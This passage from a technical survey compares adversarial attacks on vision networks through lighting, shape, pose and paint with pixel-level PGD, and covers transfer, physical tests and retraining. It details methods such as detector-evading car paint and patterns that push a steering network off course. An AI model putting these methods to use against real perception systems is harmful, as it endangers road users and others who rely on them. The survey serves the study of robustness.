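| 30,000 vertex coordinates | 1% |

In this example, one gradient is enough to find the best corner. If the derivatives differ greatly in size, only a few parameters matter and random search does better than in the table.

When the loss has many peaks, gradient steps beat random search only if they raise the share of starts that succeed by more than they reduce the number of starts. A start with four gradient steps uses five evaluations, so the attacker gets a fifth as many starts as random search. Suppose the gradient steps let each of n parameters start anywhere in an interval 1.5 times as wide as the one where the network fails. The share of starts that succeed then grows by a factor of 1.5ⁿ. With three parameters this factor is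 3.4, which is too small to make up for the fivefold reduction in starts, but with seven it is 17 and with 17 it is about 1,000. If each gradient also takes as long as ten renders, a start takes as long as 45 renders, and gradients no longer help with seven parameters but still do with 17. The factor of 1.5 is only an illustration, and a flat or noisy loss could reduce it to 1, in which case random search is better for any number of parameters.

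For up to about three parameters, a grid or random search is the better choice, and its results can also be used to check any gradient attack. With seven or more parameters, taking gradient steps from random starting points is worth trying, even if pose is among the parameters, as long as the derivatives take little compute and are reasonably accurate. Attacks on dozens of lighting coefficients or thousands of vertices need gradients.

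When a scene's lighting has useful gradients but its pose does not, an attacker can sample the pose and use gradients for the light. Venkatesh and colleagues tested a similar combination on adversarial patches, which are small squares pasted onto an image. They used CMA for the patch's position, which has no useful derivative, and gradients for its colours. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.22 with about 50 evaluations. It was 0.52 when they used CMA for both, and 0.28 when they chose positions at random and used gradients for the colours.

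## Comparison with projected gradient descent on pixels

A pixel attack almost always makes an ordinary network give a wrong answer. Zeng and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack is when it changes the scene instead. They attacked the same rendered images both ways, using the same kind of step.

### The same objects attacked both ways

The test used 233 images of objects from ShapeNet, a collection of 3D models. Two classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-34, labelled all the images correctly before the attack. Each attack took up to 120 sign-gradient steps, and the program capped pixel changes at 18. The table gives the share of images misclassified after each attack and the size of the image change. This size is the root mean square length of the colour change across all pixels, in thousandths, with each colour channel running from 0 to 1.

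| Variables attacked | Success, AlexNet | Image change, AlexNet | Success, ResNet-34 | Image change, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 5.7 | 99.6% | 5.1 |
| Surface normals | 89.3% | 10.8 | 88.4% | 9.3 |
| Lighting | 29.6% | 25.8 | 14.2% | 29.3 |
| Material | 18.9% | 25.8 | 3.4% | 55.2 |
| All three scene factors | 94.4% | 18.1 | 94.9% | 16.4 |

A change of 5.7 thousandths is less than one level per channel in an 8-bit image, while 25.8 thousandths is nearly four levels. These averages seem to cover only the successful attacks, so some are based on very few images, such as the eight behind the 3.4% success rate for material on ResNet-34.

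Surface normals accounted for most of the joint attack's success. Adding lighting and material raised the number of successes from 208 to 220 on AlexNet and from 206 to 221 on ResNet-34, but increased the change to the image by about 70%.

Zeng and colleagues picked the images that ResNet-34 classified with the highest confidence, then dropped those that AlexNet got wrong. The test therefore used the easiest images for ResNet-34, but not necessarily for AlexNet, so the lower success rates of lighting and material attacks on ResNet-34 don't show that it is the more robust network.

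Scene attacks were also slower. The correct label's average probability fell very quickly under the pixel attack, but much more slowly when the attacker changed only light or material. The limit of 120 steps may therefore explain part of the gap in success. Zeng and colleagues expect that a more powerful optimiser could find more adversarial scenes.

The results were similar for the question-answering network. The pixel attack changed 96.3% of the correct answers, with an image change of 2.1. The corresponding figures were 83.7% and 6.8 for surface normals, 48.7% and 9.5 for lighting, 8.3% and 12.3 for material, and 90.7% and 8.8 for all three together. A successful lighting attack changed the image about 4.5 times as much as a pixel attack, the same ratio as on AlexNet. Attacks on material were no more successful when the question was about an object's material. Zeng and colleagues attribute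 this to their limit on pixel changes, which left little room to alter the material.

The gap was widest in Blender, which provides no gradients. Of 102 images, the pixel attack succeeded on 99 against AlexNet and the scene attack on 14. Against ResNet-34, the pixel attack succeeded on all 102 and the scene attack on 6. In the question-answering scenes, the pixel attack succeeded on 66 of 100 targets within 500 steps, compared with 22 for the scene attack. The pixel attack reached 93 within 1,200 steps.

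These counts depend as much on the search as on the networks. Unless the parameters were rescaled, Adam's steps were too small to move the lamp far in the time allowed. A penalty also discouraged large changes to the image. With much looser limits, Alcorn and colleagues found that most random poses fooled a classifier.

### How many directions a scene can reach

Zeng and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of the image each variable affects. Changing one surface normal affects a small area, much as changing a pixel does. Changing the light from one direction, or one material parameter, affects many pixels at once, and the attacker can't adjust those pixels separately.

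A small change d in the scene parameters changes the image by approximately Jd, where J is the Jacobian of the image with respect to those parameters. Jd is a weighted sum of the columns of J, which has one column for each of the k parameters. To first order, the attacker can therefore change the image in at most k independent directions, whereas a pixel attacker can change it in n, one for each pixel value.

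Let g_J be the part of the pixel gradient g that lies in the directions the scene can reach. For an image change of Euclidean length ρ, the largest first-order gains in loss are:

- pixel attack: ρ‖g‖₂
- scene attack: ρ‖g_J‖₂

The second holds because the rest of g is perpendicular to every image change the scene can produce, so it adds nothing to the loss. To raise the loss by the same amount, the scene attack has to change the image ‖g‖₂/‖g_J‖₂ times as much as the pixel attack.

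In the earlier example of two patches under one lamp, the pixel gradient was (−3, 2), with a length of 3.61. Brightening the lamp changes the two patches in the proportion 0.25 to 0.5, and the gradient's component in this direction has a length of only 0.45. An attacker who can vary only the lamp's brightness therefore has to change the picture eight times as much as a pixel attack for the same gain. If the attacker can also swing the lamp, the first patch changes while the second stays the same. For small changes, the two parameters together can produce any combination of changes to the two pixels, so the disadvantage disappears.

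A full image has far more pixel values than a scene attack has parameters. Liu and colleagues described light with 147 coefficients, while a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) proves that k random directions out of n capture about √(k/n) of the gradient's length. If the 147 lighting directions were random, they would capture about 1/32 of it, because n is 1,024 times k. By the paper's bound, the chance of capturing less than half of that share is about 1 in 48 million. The scene attack would therefore need about 32 times as much image change as the pixel attack, or about 40 times if only the 93 coefficients that affect a matt object are counted.

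Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, tested the effect of dimension by running PGD on a ResNet-50 classifier with 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph they drew a random set of directions and let the attack move only within it. Success dropped significantly only when the attack had less than about 10% of the dimensions. Below that, a larger limit could make up for the missing directions:

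- With a Euclidean limit ε, success depended almost entirely on ε√(k/n).
- With a limit ε on each pixel value, it depended almost entirely on εk/n.

The second rule comes from attacks that could change only a random subset of the pixel values. A lamp changes nearly every pixel of an object a little, so the Euclidean rule is the closer comparison. Godfrey and colleagues show that both rules follow if the classifier is linear, which suggests that the networks behaved almost linearly at this scale.

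But a real Jacobian is not random, so the figure of 1/32 could be too high or too low. Dohmatob and colleagues show that an attack's success depends on how well the available directions line up with the network's gradients. If the gradients for many images share a few directions, an attacker who picks those directions captures much more than √(k/n). A classifier may rely partly on shading to recognise a shape, in which case changes of light would line up with its gradients better than chance.

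Lighting changes could also capture less of the pixel gradient than a random set of directions would. A lighting change is smooth across a surface, while the pixel gradients of ordinary networks tend to look like noise, so their positive and negative entries mostly cancel when the chain rule sums them over the surface. An attacker can measure this by computing g and J for one scene and comparing ‖g_J‖₂ with ‖g‖₂, which is a small calculation with 147 coefficients.

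The result for surface normals fits the dimension argument well. Normals have two parameters per pixel and the image has three, so an attacker who perturbs the normals can still change the image in most of the directions available to a pixel attack. The success rate of the attack on normals was close to that of the pixel attack.

When the attacker moves a lamp or an object, the argument holds only for small changes, because J changes with the position and the image can then change in new directions. For lighting coefficients, the argument holds for changes of any size until pixels clip. The image is linear in these coefficients up to that point, so it changes by a weighted sum of the same 147 patterns.

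Extra nonlinearity doesn't necessarily help the attacker, though. In *Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2019) used a generative network to change attributes of photographed faces, such as glasses, age and hair. Their attacks on a gender classifier became stronger when they could change more attributes, as expected from the dimension argument, but weaker when the transformation was more nonlinear, which surprised them. A more nonlinear transformation may reach more images, but gradients are less useful for searching them.

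### What the sign does for pixels

Pixel attacks usually use sign-gradient steps. Tao and colleagues point out that this is unusual elsewhere in optimisation, where sign steps serve mainly to compress gradients exchanged between machines. The main argument for sign steps is that the best first-order move within a box goes to a corner.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, tested whether the sign is necessary. They attacked an adversarially trained network on the CIFAR-10 test images, with a limit of 8/255 on each pixel value, and tuned the step size of each method separately. They compared three updates:

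- sign-gradient steps with projection
- raw-gradient steps with projection
- raw-gradient steps on a hidden variable that is never clipped

The third method, which they call raw gradient descent, works as follows:

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + αgₖ, where gₖ is the pixel gradient at x + Π(hₖ)

- hₖ is the hidden change to the image, which may exceed the limit.
- Π clips the change, so that the network only ever receives a permitted image.

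Suppose the limit is 8 and a pixel's raw steps add up to 20. Ordinary projection resets the change to 8, and a later step of −3 then takes it to 5. The hidden variable goes from 20 to 17, so the pixel's change stays at 8. A brief change in the gradient therefore doesn't undo the combined effect of many earlier steps.

| Update | Robust accuracy, 1 step | Robust accuracy, 3 steps | Robust accuracy, 7 steps | Pixels at the limit, 7 steps |
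|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign steps | 65.51% | 46.74% | 43.19% | 86.9% |
| Raw steps with projection | 58.74% | 46.70% | 44.54% | 59.1% |
| Raw steps with hidden variable | 55.65% | 45.14% | 42.88% | 70.6% |

Sign steps were the weakest at first but overtook ordinary raw steps at the fourth iteration. Yang and colleagues attribute this to sign steps pushing more pixels to the limit. With raw steps, many pixels with small derivatives hardly moved from their starting values.

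They support this with a theorem for a small network, which bounds the gain from each step by the size of the change in the image. This upper bound means that a small change can't produce a large gain, but it doesn't guarantee that a large change will. The hidden-variable method also produced the strongest attack with fewer pixels at the limit than the sign method did, so the number of pixels at the limit can't be the whole explanation.

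The differences are small. After seven steps, the strongest and weakest methods are 1.66 percentage points apart, or 166 of the 10,000 test images, and hidden-variable steps and sign steps differ by only 31 images. Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison in 19 combinations of network, data set and limit. Hidden-variable steps matched or beat sign steps in all 19, and ordinary raw steps beat sign steps in four. The advantage of hidden-variable steps was largest at the larger limit of 16/255 and shrank as the number of steps increased from 5 to 20. Replacing the first two of Auto-PGD's 100 steps with hidden-variable steps lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.33 percentage points.

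The original paper is a better source for the method's formula than the survey by Guo and colleagues, which gives a different update. The survey's version divides the gradient by its largest entry and projects the image at every step, but it omits the hidden variable, which was responsible for the difference in results.

Cheng, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Gradient Non-sign Methods*, object to the sign because it changes the direction of the step. The angle ψ between the gradient and its sign satisfies

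cos ψ = ‖g‖₁/(√n · ‖g‖₂)

when none of the n derivatives is zero. The cosine is 1 if all derivatives have the same size and approaches 1/√n if one derivative dwarfs the rest. In the paper's example, the gradient is (0.5, 0.1) and the angle is 33.7°. If the derivatives of a large image follow a bell curve around zero, the angle is about 37°.

Cheng and colleagues replaced the sign step with a normalised step of the same Euclidean length. Both rules succeeded on nearly 100% of images against ordinary networks whose gradients the attacker could use, so the choice of rule matters little for white-box pixel attacks on such networks. On other networks, the normalised step raised the success rate of the basic iterative attack by 9.8 percentage points on average.

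### Whether the sign helps scene attacks too

These experiments changed only pixels, so any conclusion from them about scene parameters is an inference. Some of the reasoning carries over, because limits on scene parameters also form a box with corners. If the loss is nearly linear inside the box, the best scene for the attack is at a corner, and sign steps of a tenth of each limit reach it in ten steps. Jain and colleagues' results for vertices fit this, since sign steps lowered accuracy more than raw steps did.

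Taking the sign of the gradient probably helps less for light on a matt object than for pixels. If each coefficient's derivative is proportional to the weight of its band, the coefficients in bands 4 and 6 supply only 12% of the first-order gain at the corner, although they make up 22 of the 31 that matter in each colour channel. A raw-gradient attack would therefore lose little by leaving them almost unchanged. In a pixel attack whose derivatives follow a bell curve, the half of the pixels with the smallest derivatives supplies about 20% of the gain.

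Taking the sign also turns the step further from the gradient in this example, by 58° compared with 37° for the pixels. How far it turns depends on the parameters' units as well. For the lamp whose power and angle had derivatives of 0.02 per watt and 3 per radian, the step turns by 45°. After rescaling, the derivatives are 2 and 3 and the step turns by 11°.

The corner of the allowed range may be a bad place to stop when optimising scene parameters. A pixel box with a limit of 8/255 is so small that the loss often keeps rising towards its edge. But a lamp that can turn by 20° may fool the network at 12° and not at 20°, and sign steps of a fixed size then move back and forth across the best angle.

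The hidden variable is easy to try on a scene, because the attacker only has to render the projected parameters and add the gradient to the unprojected ones. It should help most where a parameter reaches its limit early and the gradient is noisy. Repeating Yang and colleagues' measurement with lighting coefficients, including the share of coefficients that reach their limits, would show whether the sign plays the same role for lighting.

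### The current standard for pixel attacks

Researchers who want to measure robustness to pixel changes now mostly use AutoAttack, which the paper that introduced Auto-PGD also presented. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists its four parts:

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss
- a targeted Auto-PGD with a loss based on differences between the network's scores
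- a targeted version of FAB, which looks for the smallest change that produces an error
- Square Attack, which changes random squares of the image and uses no gradients

AutoAttack has no settings to tune, so researchers can't use a badly tuned attack to make a defence look good. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as the standard tool of RobustBench, the reference benchmark for robustness. On CIFAR-10, a typical limit on the change to each pixel is 8/255.

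It is not always the strongest attack. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that the Margin Decomposition attack beat it on 16 of 20 defended models. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) describes another attack that matched AutoAttack's results with 100 iterations instead of 4,900.

AutoAttack can be too strong to be informative on undefended networks. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) compares ordinary image classifiers using FGSM and PGD because AutoAttack reduced nearly all of them to below 10% accuracy. Small studies also still use plain PGD. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) measured robust accuracy with 20 sign steps, each a quarter of the perturbation limit, from three random starts.

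Scene attacks have no test as widely shared as AutoAttack, since researchers choose their own objects, renderers and limits. AutoAttack's Auto-PGD would carry over to any scene parameters with fixed lower and upper limits, although it often did worse than random sampling in Theau and Ducoffe's tests of camera roll. Square Attack relies on neighbouring pixels and has no obvious equivalent for a list of lighting coefficients.

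The scoring in AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, may be more useful for scenes. According to *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025), it gives every attack the same budget of forward and backward passes, then compares the change each attack needed with the smallest change any tested attack found. Counting both kinds of pass would correct a weakness in the comparison by Venkatesh and colleagues, where a gradient step counted the same as a plain evaluation.

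### How large a change to allow

Which attack is stronger depends on how large a change each may make, and the two founding papers disagree about how to measure this. Zeng and colleagues measure the change in the picture, and by that measure the scene attack is clearly weaker, because it succeeds less often and changes the picture more. Liu and colleagues consider pixel differences the wrong measure, because such differences don't correspond to anything that happens in the world. They accept a large change in the picture as long as the scene still looks natural.

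Measuring changes in the picture gives a common unit, but it penalises ordinary changes of light. If a pixel has the value 200 and its lamp gets 10% brighter, the value rises to 220, a change that exceeds the cut-off of 18. Few people would notice this in a room, and it would not normally count as an attack. A limit on changes to the picture makes sense when someone might compare it with the original, but for a camera on a street there is no original.

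To illustrate their case, Liu and colleagues give both attacks the same large limit, about 0.82, on the change in any pixel value. The pixel attack produces an obviously unnatural picture, while those with altered light or shape still look realistic. This supports the claim that scene changes can be large without looking wrong. The comparison doesn't show which attack is stronger, because a pixel attacker has no reason to use such a large limit. Zeng and colleagues' pixel attacks, for example, succeeded with changes that no viewer would see.

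The limits of a parametric norm ball have no common scale with pixel limits. Nobody can say whether 0.1 per lighting coefficient is looser or tighter than 8/255 per pixel value, and a larger limit raises the success rate of either attack. Naturalness would be a common measure, but Liu and colleagues judge it from example pictures and don't score it.

For attacks in the physical world, limiting the scene change is better justified than limiting the image change, because the scene is what the attacker can change. But it doesn't allow a direct comparison with pixel attacks. Zeng and colleagues found that lighting is an inefficient way to fool a network per unit of image change, but it could still be a serious weakness when the image may change a lot. A study could report both measures by plotting attack success against the limit on the scene and giving the image change at each point. Random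 changes within the same parametric ball are also a useful baseline, since they need no conversion between pixels and light.

Each step of a pixel attack takes one forward and one backward pass through the network, and each step of a scene attack also runs the renderer. Liu and colleagues report that Zeng and colleagues' method took 12 minutes on average to find an adversarial scene, while their own took a few seconds. Depending on the renderer, a scene attack can therefore be nearly as fast as a pixel attack or far slower.

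| | PGD on pixels | Gradient attack on a scene |
|---|---|---|
| Limits | The same for every pixel value | Different for each kind of parameter, sometimes with a limit or penalty on image change |
| Projection | Clipping, which is exact | Clipping for a box; harder for non-negative harmonic light or a limit on the picture |
| Dimension | 150,528 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels | From 3 for a skylight to over 30,000 for a mesh |
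| Smoothness | Kinks from the network | The same kinks, plus jumps at outlines and shadow edges when objects, lamps or the camera move |
| Cost per step | One forward and one backward pass through the network | The same, plus a render and its derivatives, or two renders per parameter without derivatives |
| Usual step rule | Sign-gradient steps | No standard; sign-gradient steps, raw-gradient steps and Adam are all common |

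## Whether an attack carries over to other views, models and retrained networks

The attacks described so far raised the loss for one camera view and one network. In practice, the camera may move, the light around the object may change, and the attacker may not know which network will process the image. Any of these can make an attack fail, even one that reached the highest loss in its original setting. The usual remedy is to include several views, lighting conditions or networks in the objective.

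### One objective for many conditions

Let c stand for a condition, such as a camera position or a random sample of image noise, and let L_c(θ) be the loss under that condition. To find one set of scene parameters that works under K conditions, the attacker can maximise the average loss:

maximise (1/K) Σ L_c(θ), with gradient (1/K) Σ J_cᵀg_c

Here J_c is the renderer's Jacobian under condition c, and g_c is the pixel gradient for that condition's picture. Each condition must be rendered separately, so one step takes K renders and K backward passes. Liu and colleagues summed over cameras rather than averaging, which gives the same direction but makes a raw-gradient step K times as long.

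A fixed list of conditions leaves gaps between them. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, instead drew new conditions at every step, a method they call expectation over transformation. They optimised the colour pattern on an object:

maximise the average over t of ln p(y* | t(q)) − λ · d(t(q), t(q₀))

- q is the colour pattern and q₀ the original one.
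- t is a random rendering, with its own pose, distance, lighting and background.
- p(y* | t(q)) is the probability of the chosen wrong label y*.
- d is the colour difference between the two renderings, and λ sets how strongly it counts.

A random batch of conditions gives a noisy gradient, so an attacker using sign steps should average the gradients over the batch before taking the sign, as with rendering noise.

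Athalye and colleagues used batches of 40 renderings but required only eight new poses in each. With the pose and light fixed, every pixel is a weighted sum of the pattern's colours plus a constant, so the program can reuse the weights when the pattern changes. The network still has to classify all 40 renderings. The same reuse is possible when optimising harmonic light on a fixed matt object, but not when optimising shape, because moving the vertices changes J_c.

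"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" (2018) reports tests of 200 patterns, one for each of 20 target labels on 10 objects. On average, the classifier gave the target label in 83.4% of new random renderings. Two objects were also 3D-printed, after camera noise and printing errors were added to the simulated conditions. The classifier labelled a turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs and a baseball "espresso" in 59 of 100.

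An attack generally needs a larger change to work under more conditions. For flat images that the program only rotated, shifted, rescaled, brightened or blurred with noise, the average colour difference was about a hundredth of that for the 3D objects, and the success rate was higher, at 96.4%.

### Optimising against the worst condition

An attack can reach a high average loss and still fail under some conditions. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so raising the loss from 5 to 6 in a view that already fools the network adds as much to the average as raising it from 0.1 to 1.1 in a view that doesn't. Views that the network classifies correctly with high confidence also contribute little gradient. At a loss of 0.1, the derivatives with respect to the network's scores are at most about 0.095 in magnitude, compared with 0.86 at a loss of 2.

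The alternative is to maximise the lowest loss:

maximise min L_c(θ) over θ, where the minimum is over the conditions c

The attacker then renders all K conditions but computes the gradient only for the one with the lowest loss. If a gradient takes as long as ten renders, a step with 40 conditions takes as long as 50 renders, compared with 400 when averaging over all the conditions. However, each step improves the attack under only one condition and may undo progress on another. If the conditions cover a continuous range, finding the worst one also requires a search.

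A soft minimum lies between the two objectives:

maximise −τ ln Σ exp(−L_c/τ)

Its gradient is a weighted average of the gradients for the individual conditions, with weights proportional to exp(−L_c/τ). A small τ puts nearly all the weight on the worst condition, and a large τ makes the weights nearly equal.

Suppose three camera views of an object have losses of 2.0, 1.5 and 0.1, and the derivatives with respect to one lighting coefficient are +0.3, +0.2 and −0.2. The average derivative is +0.1, so the attacker raises the coefficient, which makes the third view even less likely to fool the network. The worst-condition derivative is −0.2, so an attacker using it lowers the coefficient instead. The soft minimum has a derivative of −0.17 at τ = 0.5, the same sign as the worst condition, and +0.06 at τ = 5, the same sign as the average.

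Lou and colleagues used a version of this to design their car paint. They divided the camera positions and lighting conditions into bins and gave each bin a difficulty score based on the detector's recent confidence that the car was there. The program sampled bins with higher scores more often and updated each score by averaging it with the latest confidence, so it never had to search for the worst condition.

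They prove that this sampling follows the gradient of the soft objective. The proof uses current losses, but the scores are running averages, so the match is only approximate. Setting τ = 1 also makes the preference for hard conditions weak. If each score tracks the confidence on one image, it lies between 0 and 1 once the high starting value has faded, and the hardest bin is at most 2.7 times as likely to be sampled as the easiest. With 1,000 bins, the theorem's bound on the gap between the soft objective and the true worst case is 6.9, which is uninformative because the quantity being bounded never exceeds 1.

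The sampling still helped in practice. The paint lowered the detectors' average precision to 0.097 without sampling and to 0.068 with it. These are averages over all test conditions, so they don't show how much the worst condition improved.

### Light carries over to new views better than shape

Liu and colleagues tested how attacks made from a few cameras work from others. They sampled 500 views of a shape that the network classified correctly, optimised the light or the shape for some of them, and measured success on unseen views:

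| Views used in the attack | Adversarial light | Adversarial shape |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 0.6% |
| 5 | 64.2% | 3.6% |

The paper's text says the test covers all the views, while the table's caption mentions only unseen ones. The difference hardly matters for light, but for shape, 0.6% of 500 views is only three, and one of those could be the view used in the attack. The paper also doesn't compare the attack with random light of the same size, so some of the 64.2% may come from lighting that would confuse the network whatever its pattern.

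The gap probably arises because light has fewer variables and affects the whole object, though Liu and colleagues did not test this. The 93 coefficients that matter on a matt object can only brighten, darken or tint broad areas, so the change looks nearly the same after the camera moves a little. A finely divided mesh lets the attack create a detailed shading pattern that fits the pixel gradient of one view. After the camera moves, that pattern falls on different pixels at a different slant, where the gradient is different. Vertices on the far side also have no derivative in a single view, so the attack leaves that side unchanged.

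The size of the change may also matter. Xiao and colleagues note that the lighting changes in Liu and colleagues' attacks are visible, and a large change is more likely to keep working from a new viewpoint. An experiment could separate these explanations by restricting the shape changes to about 93 smooth deformations and letting both attacks change the image by the same amount.

Shape attacks can carry over to new views that are close to those used in the optimisation. Xiao and colleagues optimised meshes for 5, 10 or 15 compass directions around the object, then tested them from 20 unseen directions in the same range. Their attacks were targeted, meaning they aimed for a specific wrong output, which is harder than causing just any error.

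| Views used in the attack | Range of 15° | Range of 35° | Range of 60° |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 45% | 28% |
| 10 | 73% | 58% | 38% |
| 15 | 79% | 74% | 48% |

Closer spacing explains only part of the pattern. Five views across 15° are about as densely spaced as 15 views across 60°, but the success rate is 67% for the first set and 48% for the second. One mesh apparently can't fit a wide range of views as well as a narrow range.

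### Transfer to other networks

Liu and colleagues also took 5,000 adversarial scenes made on a ResNet and showed them to four other networks:

| Network | Fooled by light | Fooled by shape |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 81.2% | 70.3% |
| SqueezeNet | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| VGG | 65.0% | 58.9% |
| DenseNet | 43.5% | 40.1% |

These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often each network was wrong before the attack. Liu and colleagues chose starting scenes that the ResNet classified correctly, but they don't report the other networks' accuracy on them. AlexNet and SqueezeNet are the least accurate of the four on ordinary photographs, and they have the highest rates here. Some of the 81.2% may therefore be scenes that AlexNet already got wrong before the attack.

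Shape attacks did nearly as well as lighting attacks in this test, although they did far worse across views. If shape attacks fail across views because they closely fit one pixel gradient, they must be fitting something that the networks share. Pixel attacks often transfer between networks for the same reason.

*Analyzing and Improving Neural Networks by Generating Semantic Counterexamples through Differentiable Rendering* gives a clearer comparison, because both of its classifiers were almost perfect on the unaltered images. Jain and colleagues tested the scenes they had generated using VGG-16 on ResNet-50, and vice versa. The attacks changed pose and vertices, not lighting.

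| Attack | Made on VGG-16: accuracy of VGG-16 | Made on VGG-16: accuracy of ResNet-50 | Made on ResNet-50: accuracy of ResNet-50 | Made on ResNet-50: accuracy of VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.986 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.986 |
| Sign steps | 0.529 | 0.621 | 0.468 | 0.509 |
| Raw steps | 0.657 | 0.716 | 0.612 | 0.667 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.485 | 0.588 | 0.697 | 0.761 |

Between 75% and 90% of the drop in accuracy carried over from one network to the other. Random rotations also lowered both networks' accuracy, so the attacks may have found poses that are hard for any network trained on the same few objects. The two networks probably don't share a subtle weakness. ResNet-50 recognised at least 99.8% of the attacked aeroplanes but no more than 13.3% of the attacked boats, which suggests the result depends heavily on the object.

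In Jain and colleagues' street scenes, the attack transferred only weakly to another detector. The images cut the original detector's mean average precision by a third but lowered YOLOv3's only from 91.3 to 87.5.

### Transfer to another renderer

An attack may also depend on errors in the renderer that supplied the gradient. Xiao and colleagues tested this by making adversarial meshes with the Neural 3D Mesh Renderer, whose gradients are approximate, and then rendering them in Mitsuba, which simulates light realistically. With the camera and light unchanged, 59.8% of the meshes still fooled DenseNet and 60.9% fooled Inception-v3. The rates ranged from 32% to 83% depending on the attack's target label. The networks rarely predicted that label for the Mitsuba images, though, so the attacks carried over mainly as untargeted errors. The results table doesn't give the networks' error rate on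 unaltered meshes in Mitsuba.

A harder case is a scene whose camera and light the attacker doesn't know. The attacker has the object's mesh, its outline in the original picture and the network's weights, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Estimate the camera by matching the outline of the rendered object to the outline in the picture.
2. Estimate the light, using five distant lamps and one uniform light, by matching the brightness of the object's pixels.
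3. Optimise the mesh while adding small random changes to both estimates.
4. Render the finished mesh in Mitsuba with the original camera and light.

The random changes in step 3 are a small version of expectation over transformation. They matter because the estimated light is never exact. Light in the real scene bounces between objects and varies from place to place. Xiao and colleagues made a classifier label an airliner "hammerhead" in this way, and made a detector miss a chair by altering the shape of a rabbit figure placed in the scene. They show one example of each and report no success rate, so the method can work, but these results don't show how often.

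### From a reconstructed street to the simulator

Driving adds another difficulty, because each steering decision changes what the camera sees next. In *Generating Transferable Adversarial Simulation Scenarios for Self-Driving via Neural Rendering*, Abeysirigoonawardena, Xie and colleagues (2023) attacked a network that steers a car from camera images. The simulator CARLA gives no gradients, so they used 1,800 of its images to reconstruct a road junction as a radiance field. They added two small cars and three fire hydrants to the reconstruction, optimised their colours and positions, and then placed them in CARLA.

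The loss was the car's total distance from its intended path over the drive. Storing every picture for the backward pass would take too much memory, so the program worked backwards through the drive and carried only three numbers from each moment to the one before. It also ignored how a change in the car's position alters the next picture, because including this effect made the loss too uneven to optimise.

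The attack took 50 Adam steps, and the researchers compared it with the best of 50 random colourings. The table shows the total path error, averaged over five runs for each attack:

| Route | No attack, CARLA | Gradient attack, reconstruction | Gradient attack, CARLA | Random attack, CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 1,166 | 2,347 | 1,702 | 1,193 |
| Right turn | 1,315 | 4,105 | 2,101 | 1,476 |
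| Left turn | 1,448 | 4,125 | 2,240 | 1,158 |

In CARLA, the attacks added 28% to 45% as much error over a drive without an attack as they had in the reconstruction. The researchers attribute the drop to visual flaws in the reconstruction. They had trained the steering network partly on reconstructed images, so its errors were not simply due to an unfamiliar style of image.

They repeated the test with a small robot car on an indoor track. These attacks were sensitive to the car's starting position, so the researchers optimised over several random starts together. When the adversarial pattern was pasted digitally into the camera image, the path error rose from 48 to 248. When a monitor beside the track displayed the pattern, the error averaged 76, with a standard deviation of 48 across runs. Random patterns gave about 47 in both cases. The pattern on the monitor sometimes drove the car off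 the track, but its effect was much smaller and less reliable than that of the digital version. The researchers suspect that the screen altered the pattern's appearance.

### Paint that has to work under changing light

Lou and colleagues designed their paint using YOLOv3 and tested it in CARLA on 4,320 pictures, one for each combination of six kinds of weather, four distances, ten camera heights and 18 directions. An average precision of 1 means perfect detection.

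| Detector | Unpainted car | Painted car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0.525 | 0.023 |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.571 | 0.022 |
| PVT | 0.731 | 0.252 |
| GLIP | 0.939 | 0.675 |
| DINO | 0.899 | 0.742 |

The paint carried over almost completely to Faster R-CNN but only slightly to DINO. GLIP and DINO were also the best at finding the unpainted car, so success against older detectors is a poor predictor of success against stronger ones. When Lou and colleagues removed the part of the method that separates the surface from the light, the attack weakened, and average precision over six detectors rose from 0.068 to 0.126. Accounting for light during optimisation seems to help, though that part of the method also keeps the paint consistent between views.

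For a physical test, the paint was printed on stickers and put on a 1:24 model car. YOLOv3's average precision fell from 0.913 to 0.185 in normal light, 0.303 in strong light and 0.364 in low light. The mean over the three lighting conditions was 0.284, compared with 0.328 for ACTIVE, the best rival paint. The paper's text names a weaker rival as the closest, which makes the lead look larger. The paint was designed on YOLOv3, so this experiment tests transfer to real light but not to another detector.

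### Retraining on adversarial light

An attack may also stop working once the network's owner retrains it on adversarial scenes. Liu and colleagues tested this on a network for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. In every pass through the training data, they added 100 rendered images of oranges under adversarial light and updated the light to fool the current network. For comparison, they trained some networks with 100 images of randomly lit oranges and others with no added images.

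They then photographed real oranges 500 times in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on them. The table gives the average accuracy of five networks on these photographs:

| Added training images | Accuracy on real oranges |
|---|---|
| None | 4.6% |
| 100 under random light | 40.4% |
| 100 under adversarial light | 65.8% |

Simply adding rendered oranges produced more than half of the improvement, but adversarial light added another 25 percentage points. Larger changes in the light probably don't explain this extra gain. The random changes reached 0.5 per coefficient and had a typical Euclidean length of 3.5, while the adversarial changes had a length of at most 1.5 if their steps were normalised.

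A more serious weakness is that every added image and every test photograph shows an orange. A network that labelled any round object under odd light "orange" would score well. All three kinds of network scored about 77% on the ordinary CIFAR-100 test, but that test contains few pictures resembling the laboratory scene, so it hardly rules this out. Photographs of apples or balls under the same projector would show whether the networks had learned to cope with the lighting or only to favour one label. The result also doesn't show that the benefit extends to other classes, shiny surfaces or ordinary daylight. Liu and colleagues call these experiments preliminary.

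### Retraining on adversarial shape and pose

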